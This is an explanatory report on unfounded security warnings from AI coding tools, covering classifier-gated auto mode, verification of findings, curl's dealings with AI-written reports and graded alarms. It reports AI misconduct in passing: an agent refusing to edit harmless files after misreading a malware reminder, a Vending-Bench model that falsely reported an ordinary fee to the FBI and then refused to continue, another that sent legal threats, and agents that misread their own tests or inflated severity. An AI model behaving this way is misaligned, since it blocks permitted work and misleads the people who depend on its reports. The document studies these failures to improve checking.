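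The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89.0%. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, and testers would still have had to answer every prompt.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions are not typical and developers who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

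Auto mode should also reduce habituation, because developers see far fewer prompts. This could lead them to pay more attention to the agent's security warnings too. The research on notifications suggests that a developer who approves dozens of harmless requests a day will pay less attention when the agent reports an SQL injection flaw in the same window and style, even if every earlier report was true. The agent could reduce this effect by making its warnings look different from its requests.

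When the agent asks for approval because the classifier has blocked an action, it is in effect passing on a warning, which can be false. If the classifier often blocks harmless commands, developers will have good reason to approve these requests without much thought. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but it does not report how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

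## How AI tools come to raise unfounded warnings, and what checking removes

AI tools give unfounded security warnings for many reasons, including misleading function names and instructions that make the tools suspicious of everything. Checking findings before reporting them removes many of these warnings, but it also removes some warnings about real flaws.

### Code that resembles a flaw

Language models learn from code and security reports in which certain functions often appear near flaws. In the C language, for example, malloc reserves memory and memcpy copies it. Misusing either can be dangerous, but safe programs use them all the time. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that such function names can lead a model to report a familiar kind of vulnerability in safe code.

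A 2025 study by Zhang et al., cited in the survey, changed the variable names and surface syntax of programs without changing what they did. The model's verdicts shifted dramatically, so it must have been relying partly on appearance. At the web shop, an assistant with this weakness might report an injection flaw because a variable called "user_input" appears near a database command. The studies in this part of the survey date from 2022 to 2025, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

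Conventional scanners also flag safe code when their rules are too broad. Ding, Dong and colleagues think a language model's false reports are harder to dismiss because they read like careful analysis. Some AI tools rewrite a conventional scanner's weak alerts as polished reports.

### Missing and invented facts

An assistant often sees only part of a system. It may read a web shop's search page but not the file that builds the parameterized query, or the network settings that block outside access to an administration page.

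Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, gives another example in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, an interview by Zorz (2026). A software library may contain a method that runs commands on the computer, and this may be the library's purpose. The method is a vulnerability only if running commands is an unintended side effect, and attackers can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it, but reading the method alone doesn't show whether either condition holds.

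A model's knowledge can also be out of date. In Agarwal's bug-hunting campaigns, agents twice refused a task, wrongly claiming that certain entries in the public register of vulnerabilities did not exist. A coding assistant could make the same mistake about a newly released software package and warn that it is fake.

When a model lacks a fact, it may invent a plausible one. Ding, Dong and colleagues give the examples of made-up vulnerability ID numbers, functions that don't exist and attacks whose steps don't connect. An agent that can run programs could catch such errors by testing its claims, but agents sometimes misread their own test results. The report then looks as though a tool has confirmed it, as happened with the wolfSSL test described earlier, which detected its own calculation.

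### Requests that invite findings

Asking an assistant to find the vulnerabilities in a file implies that there are some. Ding, Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ullah et al. in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, seemingly because the request suggested they were there.

Such a request probably lowers the model's threshold for warning without making it better at telling flawed code from safe code. Asking for only high-confidence findings would probably raise it again. Benchmarks that mainly reward finding flaws, such as RealVuln, give companies a reason to build tools with a low threshold.

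### A malware reminder on every file

In 2026, developers complained that Claude Code attached a reminder about malware to every file it read. According to the personal blog rentierdigital, a developer who recorded the agent's network traffic counted 10,040 of these reminders for one user over 32 days, or about 314 a day, and none of the files was malware. The blog puts the cost of processing them at about $133 per user per month.

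Users saw an agent that sometimes refused to work, rather than 10,040 false warnings, because the reminder was addressed to the model. According to rentierdigital, the reminder told the model to consider whether the file was malware and then not to change the code, without making clear that the second instruction applied only to malware. When one developer got the model to explain how it had read the text, it listed two separate rules. It could therefore decide that a file was harmless and still refuse to edit it.

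*Regression*, a post on the forum Hacker News, describes the same problem in another Anthropic product, Claude Managed Agents. The agent checked each file, confirmed that it wasn't malware, and then stopped because it read the reminder as a ban on writing code. The user's company had to pay for these sessions.

Both accounts describe needless refusals, not false reports of malware. But checking every file for something as rare as malware would make false reports likely. If the model wrongly flagged only 1 file in 1,000, this user would have received about 10 false warnings in 32 days and no true ones.

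Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that the company used to give Claude Code strict general rules to avoid the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, and accepted that the rules would sometimes be wrong. With its newer models, it prefers to let the model use judgement. GitHub Security Lab has also found that too many instructions can limit a model's performance. It tests prompts against each other and discards added instructions that don't help. A company could test a security reminder the same way, by counting true and false warnings with and without it.

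### An ordinary fee reported as a cybercrime

An agent that works alone for a long time can also build a false warning on an earlier mistake. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested how well language models could run a simulated vending machine business. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its orders had arrived as soon as the delivery date came, but they were due later that day. It told a second agent to fill the machine, and the attempt failed because the goods weren't there yet.

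The model also wrongly concluded that the business would fail after 10 days without sales. It sent urgent messages to an executive team, got no help and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 daily fee, the model first complained of unauthorized charges, then reported "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime" involving a compromised vending machine to the FBI's cybercrime division. Prompted to carry on, it refused and replied that the matter was now one for the police.

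The $2 charge was real, and the email gave dates and other details. Someone who looked up the charge would have found it and might have taken the report more seriously. The mistake was the claim that the business had closed, which the email stated as fact. So when an agent gives a security warning late in a long task, the user may need to check its earlier assumptions as well as the evidence it cites.

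This was the shortest of the model's five runs, and on average it made more money than any other model in the test. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, made a similar mistake. It checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money without sending the goods. It then sent the supplier daily demands and legal threats. Both models are now old, and we can't tell from a few bad runs how often current agents give such warnings.

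### How many findings prove true

In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), from the American standards agency NIST and two universities, collected results from many AI tools that look for software flaws. The table shows some of the rates they reported, together with Agarwal's figure for his own agents.

| Tool | Where it looked | Who judged the findings | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
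| **RepoAudit, 2025** | Software projects | The projects' maintainers | 94% |
| **XBOW, 2025** | Targets of bug bounty programs | The programs | 72% of 886 |
| **An agent system, 2025** | Android apps | The system itself | 97% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, 2026** | Software that experts had examined for years | Independent firms | 90.6% of 1,752 |
| **Agarwal's Claude and Codex agents, 2026** | OpenSSL, wolfSSL and other software | Other agents, practical tests and Agarwal | about 21% of 171 |

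Other tools have also done well in 2026. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. On one company's code, 94.5% of the reports from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. By contrast, maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025.

The high rates show that AI tools can now be right in most of their warnings, even in software with few flaws left to find. But Lbath and colleagues were looking for the best performance anyone had demonstrated, so their figures are weak evidence of how the average coding assistant performs.

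### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference between 21% and 90% comes from whether the researchers counted findings before or after checking. Agarwal counted every candidate flaw his agents suggested, whereas the high rates are for findings that had usually passed some checks first. The same tool could score 21% before checking and 90% after. An assistant that comments on each code change as it reads may give developers something closer to the unchecked findings.

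Rates also depend on which findings are left out. XBOW had submitted 1,060 reports by June 2025, and the 72% covers only the 886 that the bounty programs had closed. The rate for all 1,060 would be between about 60%, if none of the remaining reports were genuine, and about 77%, if all of them were. Counting only the 130 reports that had led to a fix by then would give a rate of 12%.

Whether a warning counts as false also depends on who judges it. An outside firm may check only whether a flaw exists, while a maintainer may also consider whether an attacker could reach it and whether it is worth fixing. The maintainer would then call a nuisance warning false even though the firm called it true. A system that checks its own findings, like the one for Android apps, may repeat the mistake that produced them.

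A tool's predictive value also falls when flaws are rare, as it did at the web shop. For these reasons, a company can't tell from a published rate how many false warnings its developers will get. It would have to check a sample of the warnings on its own code.

None of these rates accounts for the flaws a tool missed, so a tool can improve its rate by not reporting difficult cases. Lbath and colleagues measured the share of findings that are true partly because nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered in real software.

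### What it means that scanners disagree

In August 2026, Contrast Security, which monitors running applications for attacks, reported that three AI scanners it ran on the same code agreed on 5% of their findings (Markovic, 2026, *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). When the company ran one scanner three times on identical code, the scanner reproduced 17% of its own findings.

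These figures come from a vendor whose product works differently, and they favour that vendor. They also don't show that most of the findings were false. Suppose three scanners never give a false warning, but each finds a random third of the real flaws. Only 1 flaw in 27 would appear in all three lists, while 19 in 27 would appear in at least one. The scanners would agree on 1 finding in 19, or about 5%, even though every finding was true. Similarly, a single scanner that found a random half or so of the real flaws each time would repeat about 17% of its findings in all three runs.

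Low agreement could also come from scanners reporting different nonexistent flaws each time, and only checking the findings can show which explanation is right. In either case, low agreement is a reason not to trust a run that reports no flaws, because the next run may find one it missed. It also means developers shouldn't dismiss a warning just because it disappears when they ask the assistant again.

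In Contrast's comparison, scanning two million lines of code cost about $315, while sorting through the findings cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much. The exact ratio depends on wages and on how many findings are true, but a gap this large might tempt a company to send users the findings and leave the checking to them.

### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

Asking other AI models to check a finding is much cheaper than asking people, but the false OpenSSL report described earlier shows how their checks can fail.

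The supposed flaw was a padding oracle. OpenSSL encrypts these messages with a one-time key, then pads the key and encrypts it too. An attacker sends the software many altered versions of the encrypted key. If the software reacts differently when an altered version decrypts to something with valid padding, the attacker can gradually work out the original key.

The agents reasoned that the software would extract the real key and continue if the padding was valid, and fail if it was not. This is true only of the original message. When an altered version happens to have valid padding, the software extracts a wrong key, and the message fails a later integrity check. From outside, this failure looks the same as one caused by invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing.

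None of the reviewers noticed the mistake. Agarwal had used more than 80 agents in the OpenSSL campaign, some with instructions to refute findings. According to his summary, all of them endorsed the flaw, although his detailed account mentions only the ten reviewers described earlier, one of which used a more capable model. The agents rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, and only a practical test showed that it didn't exist.

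Agarwal afterwards required a practical test before he would report any security flaw, and developed a four-stage review process. In the first stage, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it isn't. Those two see only the claim, not the first agent's reasoning. The second stage uses five agents with different amounts of information. The third consists of a practical test of the flaw and a reassessment of its severity. In the fourth, a model from a different company reviews the flaw.

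The checking process rejected about 135 of 171 candidate flaws, most of them in the first two stages. In the two campaigns that used the finished version, it rejected 25 of 30. It also lowered the severity rating in 8 of 9 cases, so the agents tended to exaggerate flaws as well as invent them.

These results don't show which stage helped most, because Agarwal worked alone, changed the process as he went, and assigned many rejections to stages afterwards. Some rejected candidates may also have been real, since the agents dismissed many by argument alone.

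### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people who check something separately, because models learn from much of the same text and are more likely to make the same mistake. Agarwal cites research by Kim et al. (2025) in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable models made more similar errors.

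Models also tend to accept what they are asked to judge. In another study that Agarwal cites, AI judges accepted 96% of valid results but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Suppose an assistant has 100 possible findings, 20 of them real, and a reviewer accepts 96% of the real ones and 75% of the false ones. The reviewer would accept about 19 real findings and 60 false ones, so an accepted finding would have only about a 24% chance of being real.

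If ten such reviewers all make the same mistakes, a warning they all accept still has a 24% chance of being real. If their mistakes are completely independent, the chance rises to about 75%, but all ten will accept only about 13 of the 20 real flaws. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, and a developer who reads "confirmed by ten agents" can't tell how independent their mistakes are.

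Unanimous rejection has the same weakness. The agents that wrongly dismissed the lcms2 bug had all accepted the same estimate of how much data an attacker would need. The agent that corrected their mistake had instead been assigned to search for a smaller trigger.

Disagreement can be more useful than agreement, especially when it comes from a reviewer that hasn't seen the others' reasoning. In the wolfSSL campaign, a reviewer that started afresh found a byte-order error that three agents had all made. Reviewers built on another company's model also help. One found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that agents from a single model family had approved, and such reviewers rejected about five candidates that had passed the earlier stages.

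A practical test provides a different kind of evidence, because its result depends on what the software does. OpenSSL may respond in a way that no one expected.

### Checking a finding before reporting it

One useful check is reachability analysis, which tests whether data from an attacker can get to the suspicious code. At GitHub Security Lab, AI agents begin an audit by building a threat model before they look for flaws. They list the application's components, the points where data comes in and the actions users can take, and for most of these they record what the developers intended. This helps with false warnings that come from missing context, such as reports that flag a method for running commands when its developers meant it to do so.

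Reachability analysis can fail if the agent overlooks a route into the code or underestimates the attacker, as in the lcms2 case. It also does not catch a flaw that exists only in the assistant's description, unless the agent rereads the code.

A stronger check is to reproduce the flaw. To test the report of an injection flaw in the web shop, the assistant could run a copy of the shop with invented customers and search for text containing a quotation mark and a condition that is always true. If every customer's orders appear, the flaw is real. If the search finds nothing, this attack doesn't work on that page, although another might.

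After the misleading wolfSSL test, Agarwal made it a rule that a test must measure the behaviour of the software under attack. A simple safeguard is to run the same test on a version known to be safe. If the attack seems to succeed there too, the test is wrong.

The third check is review by someone who didn't produce the finding. At GitHub Security Lab, a researcher checks every report by hand before sending it and includes a working demonstration of the flaw. Researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, so maintainers know whom to ask. The researchers also help write and test the fix. Stöckli says the lab tries to take on the extra work that false findings create. He believes this approach contributes to the 95% fix rate the lab reports.

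Evidence from a larger set of reports also favours review but is hard to interpret. Lbath and colleagues found that software owners had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm reviewed first and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. The review may have removed false reports, but the two groups may also have differed in severity or in how long ago Anthropic sent them. Lbath and colleagues note that two bug bounty programs now require proof with each report, but nobody has measured the effect.

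### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft combined several of these checks in a pilot called Codename MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

In a trial described in 商傳媒's news report *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned open-source projects, including the image editor ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand whether each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix, spending an average of about two days per project.

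By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a new release. At least 55 of the reports were therefore useful. The other 44 may have been false, or maintainers may have agreed with them but not had time to fix them yet.

The checking saved maintainers many hours of reading. One ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, even 2,000 unchecked findings would have taken maintainers 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read, compared with about 50 to 100 hours for the 99 reports.

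Many of the thousands of other findings were duplicates, and some may have been real flaws that the researchers couldn't confirm, so they can't all be counted as false. The pilot also had no comparison group of maintainers who received unchecked findings, so it can't show whether receiving checked reports made maintainers more willing to act on later ones.

### Real flaws that fail the check

Some flaws are hard to reproduce. They may appear only when two operations happen at almost the same moment, only on unusual hardware, or only on a system as large as the one customers use. If an assistant reports only what it can reproduce, it will omit many of these flaws, and the developer won't know it had identified them as possible.

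The web shop's assistant gives 59 warnings a year, 9 true and 50 false, and misses one flaw. Suppose it has to reproduce each flaw before warning about it, and this removes 48 false warnings and 2 true ones. The share of warnings that are true rises from 15% to 78%, but missed flaws rise from one to three.

Whether the filter helps depends on how many of the original warnings the developers would have checked. If they would have checked all 59, the filter saves them 25 hours of checking but discards warnings about two real flaws that each cause 40 hours of work, so they are worse off. But if the cry-wolf effect had led them to check fewer than about 78%, and they check every warning that passes the filter, they will now fix more flaws than before, even though the filter discards some correct warnings.

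The assistant doesn't have to discard every finding it can't reproduce. Agarwal let candidate findings with strong arguments but no successful test go on to the final review, marked as unconfirmed. He also rented cloud computers to test flaws he couldn't reproduce on his own machine. He suggests adding an agent that argues for any finding the others have unanimously rejected, but he hasn't tested this.

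He did not measure how many real flaws his process rejected, and the lcms2 bug is the only one he knows of. Microsoft reports that MDASH, which has separate agents for scanning, debate, validation and building exploits, found 96% of the past flaws in one Windows component and all of those in another (InfoQ, 2026). But people had already confirmed these flaws. Flaws that a reproduction test discards are likely to be harder to confirm, so MDASH may miss a larger share of them.

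## Open-source maintainers and AI-written vulnerability reports

From 2023, many people ran AI tools on open-source software and sent the findings, without checking them, to maintainers, who look after a project's code and decide what goes into it. Any report might describe a real flaw, so the maintainers had to read them all.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has up to 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI-written vulnerability reports since they began. A person passed on each warning, whereas an assistant warns its own user directly. But the warnings came from language models, many were false, and the same few people had to deal with them for years.

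### The first invented reports

In 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Bounties always attract some people who send in whatever a scanner flags and hope for money. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a post from January 2024, Stenberg wrote that such reports had rarely wasted much time because the team could recognize them quickly. Of the 415 reports up to then, 64 described real security flaws, 77 mostly described ordinary bugs, and the other 66% were neither.

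Only about 15% of the reports identified real security vulnerabilities, but Stenberg considered the bounty a success. This fits the rule that a low predictive value is tolerable when false warnings take little effort to check.

AI made false vulnerability reports more time-consuming for maintainers. In autumn 2023, the day before the curl project was due to disclose a serious flaw, someone reported that the details had already leaked. The reporter had used Bard, then Google's chatbot, which had mixed up facts about older flaws. Because the reporter mentioned Bard, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, soon closed the report.

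A report on 28 December took longer. It described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. It was written in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes, couldn't find the overflow and asked where it was. The reporter replied with more made-up claims, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that a worthless report takes more time to reject the better it looks.

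### A crash that never happened

evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, reported that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, and perhaps run its own code on the user's computer. The report, which became public on 4 May 2025, included instructions for setting up such a server, a demonstration of the attack and an analysis of the crash.

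*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg explained what was wrong with this report. The function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes, was fake. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October 2026, lists the fabrications in what seems to be the same report. According to the slides, the crash does not happen either, and the values supposedly stored in the processor at the time were made up.

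Debugger output is normally good evidence that a report is valid because it comes from the running program, but here it came from the same source as the claim. Searching curl's code for the function takes seconds and would have shown that something was badly wrong, but Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report because he was still inexperienced with such fakes. A developer who gets a long warning from an assistant can likewise start by checking that the functions and files it names exist. This would catch invented ones, but not a misreading of real code like the one behind the false OpenSSL report.

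### Forms, bans and the end of the bounty

By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's vulnerability reports to curl had proved genuine, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Curl's security team classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning careless AI-made reports. Three or four of the team's seven members spent half an hour to three hours each on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine flaw. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

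The reports that the team recognized as AI slop can explain only part of the fall in quality. Only about 6% of the other reports were genuine, still far below the earlier 15%. Stenberg wrote that poor reports apparently written by people had also increased, although the team often suspected AI there too. It is therefore uncertain how much of the fall was due to AI.

The curl team first tried to deter individual reporters. It added a question about AI use to the submission form. Brockmeier writes that people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. The team also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. HackerOne, the platform through which curl received reports, lowers the reputation of people whose reports fail, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose. Some people suggested a fee that curl would refund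 for good reports. Stenberg thought this would reduce the number of reports, but that it seemed hostile for a project that wanted to be open to everyone.

Stenberg suspected that money was the main attraction, since curl paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. At the end of January 2026, curl ended the bounty and left HackerOne for the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg estimated that by then only one report in 20 or 30 was real.

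He still trusted AI tools in general. In the talk that Brockmeier describes, he said they had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl over 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool, and about 50 led to fixes. The team was willing to review AI findings from its own tools or from a researcher it could talk to, even while it was banning strangers who sent them.

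### Reports become numerous and mostly sound

Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the number of reports fell substantially after the bounty ended, though he wasn't sure whether the lack of money or the move to GitHub was responsible. GitHub did not let the team publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying rewards.

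Reports soon arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. But Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In October he added that invented reports had practically disappeared since spring, although AI had played some part in every recent report.

| Period | Real security flaws | Ordinary bugs | Invented or careless AI reports |
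|---|---|---|---|
| **2019 to January 2024** | 15% | about 19% | A few early cases |
| **January to early July 2025** | about 5% | No separate figure | about 20% |
| **Spring 2026** | 15–16% | Clearly higher than before | No longer a problem |
| **2026, up to early November** | No separate figure | about 43% | Practically none since spring |

It is hard to say how much ending the bounty contributed to this improvement, because AI tools were getting better at the same time. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. These projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying for reports that winter, so better tools probably explain most of the change. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed the trend were more likely to answer.

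Projects that pay no bounties can also receive a flood of reports. Brockmeier mentions someone at Stenberg's talk whose project had never paid a bounty but had received 600% more security reports.

The curl team's trust recovered even though the project received more wrong security warnings. For every 100 reports it received in early 2025, it received roughly 200 over the same length of time in spring 2026. At the published rates, reports of real flaws rose from 5 to about 31, while reports that did not describe a real flaw rose from 95 to about 169. Trust probably recovered because far fewer of the wrong reports were worthless.

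### Bugs reported as security flaws

In his slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. A bug is a security flaw only if an attacker can use it to harm someone. For example, an AI tool might find that curl crashes when a program combines its options in a bizarre way. If no real program does this, fixing the bug doesn't protect anyone from an attack.

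In May 2026, curl received a report, made with Anthropic's Mythos model, that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed with one, considered another an ordinary bug and rejected three because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, hardly any of them false positives.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted 5, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that 3 weren't bugs. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted a few more earlier in the year.

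All 40 rejected warnings were unfounded, but 36 of them pointed to something worth fixing, so investigating them was usually useful. If the 2026 figures in the table are typical of the whole year, nearly 60% of reports identified a real problem of some kind, compared with about 34% before 2024.

This may be why trust recovered even though about 85% of the reports were still false security warnings. People may judge a source of warnings both by how often the warnings are true and by what they gain from checking them.

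### How far the pattern holds

Other projects also changed their view of AI reports in early 2026. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March the Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said poor AI submissions had given way to "real reports". The same month, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported fixing flaws found by AI. The flaws came with test cases its developers could run.

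Bounty programs nevertheless continued to close. HackerOne had paused some bounties by early April, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty program for open-source software. The news headlines that Liu and colleagues cite attribute HackerOne's pause to a "remediation crisis", meaning that people were finding flaws faster than others could fix them, and Google's decision to "AI spam". The closures are therefore not all evidence of distrust, and junk reports may have remained a problem for some organisations after they had almost disappeared at curl.

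### What happened to 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues studied how maintainers responded to 120,918 public bug reports in 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026. Two language models each classified every report and the discussion below it, and three people settled the disagreements.

They found signs of AI use in 3,000 reports. In 2,508 of these, which they call AI-assisted, a person had come across the bug and used AI to help diagnose it, propose a fix or write the report. In another 396, AI had discovered the bug. In the remaining 96, maintainers suspected AI use but could not confirm it.

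The researchers counted the actions maintainers took within 30 days, such as asking for information, trying to reproduce the bug, investigating the code or suggesting a fix.

| | AI-discovered | AI-assisted | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maintainer actions per report** | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| **Difference from other reports in the same project and quarter** | −0.93 | +0.46 | |
| **Difference in actions to validate the bug** | −0.44 | +0.24 | |
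| **Reports without a clear verdict** | 62% | 47% | 43% |
| **Share valid, among reports with a verdict** | 68% | 61% | 51% |

Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports got any reply from a maintainer within 90 days. Of the 160 closed in that time, 71 had no clear verdict and no comments.

### Distrust or a difference in quality

These results could mean that maintainers distrust bugs found by AI, or that such bugs deserve less attention. Liu and colleagues compared reports only within the same project and three-month period, so busy projects or general changes over time can't easily explain the gap. But they did not adjust for the bug's severity, how someone found it or who reported it.

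How a bug was found probably matters a lot. About half of the AI-discovered bugs came from reading source code, while about two-thirds of those in other reports came from using the software. A maintainer has good reason to first help someone whose program is crashing. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that reports of AI-discovered bugs may lack a person who can answer questions, but they did not test either idea.

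AI-discovered reports were missing an average of 0.85 out of seven basic items, such as the steps that trigger the bug, compared with 1.65 for other reports, so poor presentation doesn't seem to be the cause.

It is harder to judge how many of the AI-discovered bugs were real. Maintainers confirmed 68% of those on which they reached a verdict, which was not significantly different from the rate for comparable reports, but they may have picked the most promising ones to investigate. About 247 reports had no clear verdict. If 68% of these were also valid, maintainers left about 167 real bugs unconfirmed, but the number would be much lower if they had already picked out most of the valid reports.

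AI-assisted reports got more attention than others, which a general distrust of AI would not explain. But some of that attention may have been suspicion, because maintainers also asked these reporters for more information. Liu and colleagues think maintainers were trying to separate what the reporter had seen from what the AI had guessed. This caution seems justified, since maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 test cases that were clearly AI-made (24%), compared with 5% of others.

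The researchers also found that reports were more likely to be valid when AI had helped reproduce the bug, but not when it had only helped write the report. If maintainers know this from experience, a well-written report should impress them less than it did in 2023.

The study is only indirect evidence about security warnings because it covers public bug reports of every kind, and people usually report serious vulnerabilities in private. Reports from people who hid their use of AI would mostly be counted as "other" reports, so the comparison shows how maintainers treated visible AI use.

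### Why distrust fell on a whole group

Distrusting individual reporters did not work at curl, because most of them had never contacted the project before and anyone who got a bad reputation could start again under a new name. The team had little basis for judging a new reporter except how reliable unknown reporters had been in general. Ending the bounty also took the reward away from skilled researchers who had done nothing wrong, as Stenberg acknowledged when he first considered it.

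There is some evidence that a reporter's record also affects decisions. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, analysed 9,942 published reports from HackerOne. When two nearly identical reports about the same type of weakness got different verdicts, the reporter with the higher reputation tended to get the better one. This may be bias, but experienced reporters may also choose better targets, and similar reports can describe flaws of different importance.

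Projects could use a language model to reject invalid reports before people read them, but the models that Zheng and colleagues tested were too lenient. GPT-5 accepted 91% of valid reports but rejected only 28% of invalid ones. If curl had used such a filter in early 2025, when 5% of its reports were genuine, only about 6% of the remaining reports would have been genuine. Newer models may do better.

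The curl team kept investigating the reports it received throughout 2025, which does not fit the usual cry-wolf effect. There is no public sign that it dismissed a real flaw because of earlier false reports. Like the plant operators in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the maintainers could check each claim, so they kept checking, even though this took a lot of time. They protected themselves by changing the rules for submitting reports.

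Companies and developers who use AI assistants have similar options. A team tired of false warnings may keep reading them for months and then switch off the assistant's security reviews.

Reading every report also helped restore trust. Stenberg changed his mind less than two months after curl returned to HackerOne, and he saw the improvement because he was still reading what people sent. If the team had automatically rejected everything that looked AI-written, it might have kept distrusting reports after they improved, like the developer who stops checking warnings.

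The recovery was partial. The project still pays no rewards, and Stenberg now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words and include a program that demonstrates it. These requirements make a report easier to check even if the team knows nothing about the sender.

### When true reports are also a burden

Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' workload. In his slides, Stenberg says each issue takes hours to days of work and better reports take longer. A maintainer can close an invented report as soon as they find that the function it describes doesn't exist. The team has to understand a real flaw, judge its severity, find which versions it affects, fix it and publish an explanation. Several people may also run the same tools and report the same flaw separately.

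By mid-2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Stenberg wrote that he spent nearly all his working days on them and worried about his teammates. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarizes a similar argument by six authors writing for a computing association. They accept that AI contributions may improve, but point out that people will still have to assess the extra contributions.

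Checking findings before reporting them removes false warnings, but a project that receives 50 accurate reports still needs people to fix 50 flaws. An AI company could reduce this work by sending a tested fix with each report, or by holding back trivial findings while the maintainers deal with serious ones.

Too many true reports can also lead a project to stop accepting them. In July 2026, curl refused all vulnerability reports, except from customers with paid support, so that its maintainers could rest. On 15 September, six weeks after it reopened, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws found in curl in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought forward the next release. If the researcher had found it in early July, curl would not have accepted the report until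 3 August.

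## How an agent should word a security claim it is unsure of

An assistant is sometimes still unsure of a finding after checking it. It can then say nothing and risk missing a real threat, warn as if it were sure and risk an unfounded warning, or warn and say how sure it is. The third option helps only if readers respond sensibly to the stated uncertainty. Engineers tried a simple version of it long before language models, by building alarms with more than two levels.

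### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, indicates how likely a fault is. It might show a yellow light for a possible fault and a red light for a probable one, whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with only four people. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the graded alarm improved responses when people also had a difficult steering task. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that people with a graded alarm answered fewer alarms overall but more of the true ones, especially when they were busy.

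Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested 44 students in the simulated chemical plant described earlier. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The alarm system flagged 68, and 43% of these alerts were true. For one group, every alert was red. For a second, alerts were red (88% true) or yellow (29% true). For a third, they were red (88%), amber (50%) or yellow (18%). The students learned these percentages beforehand but couldn't check individual containers.

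| Alert colours | Red alerts answered | Amber alerts answered | Yellow alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red only** | 38 of 68 | | |
| **Red and yellow** | 16 of 16 | | 12 of 52 |
| **Red, amber and yellow** | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 |

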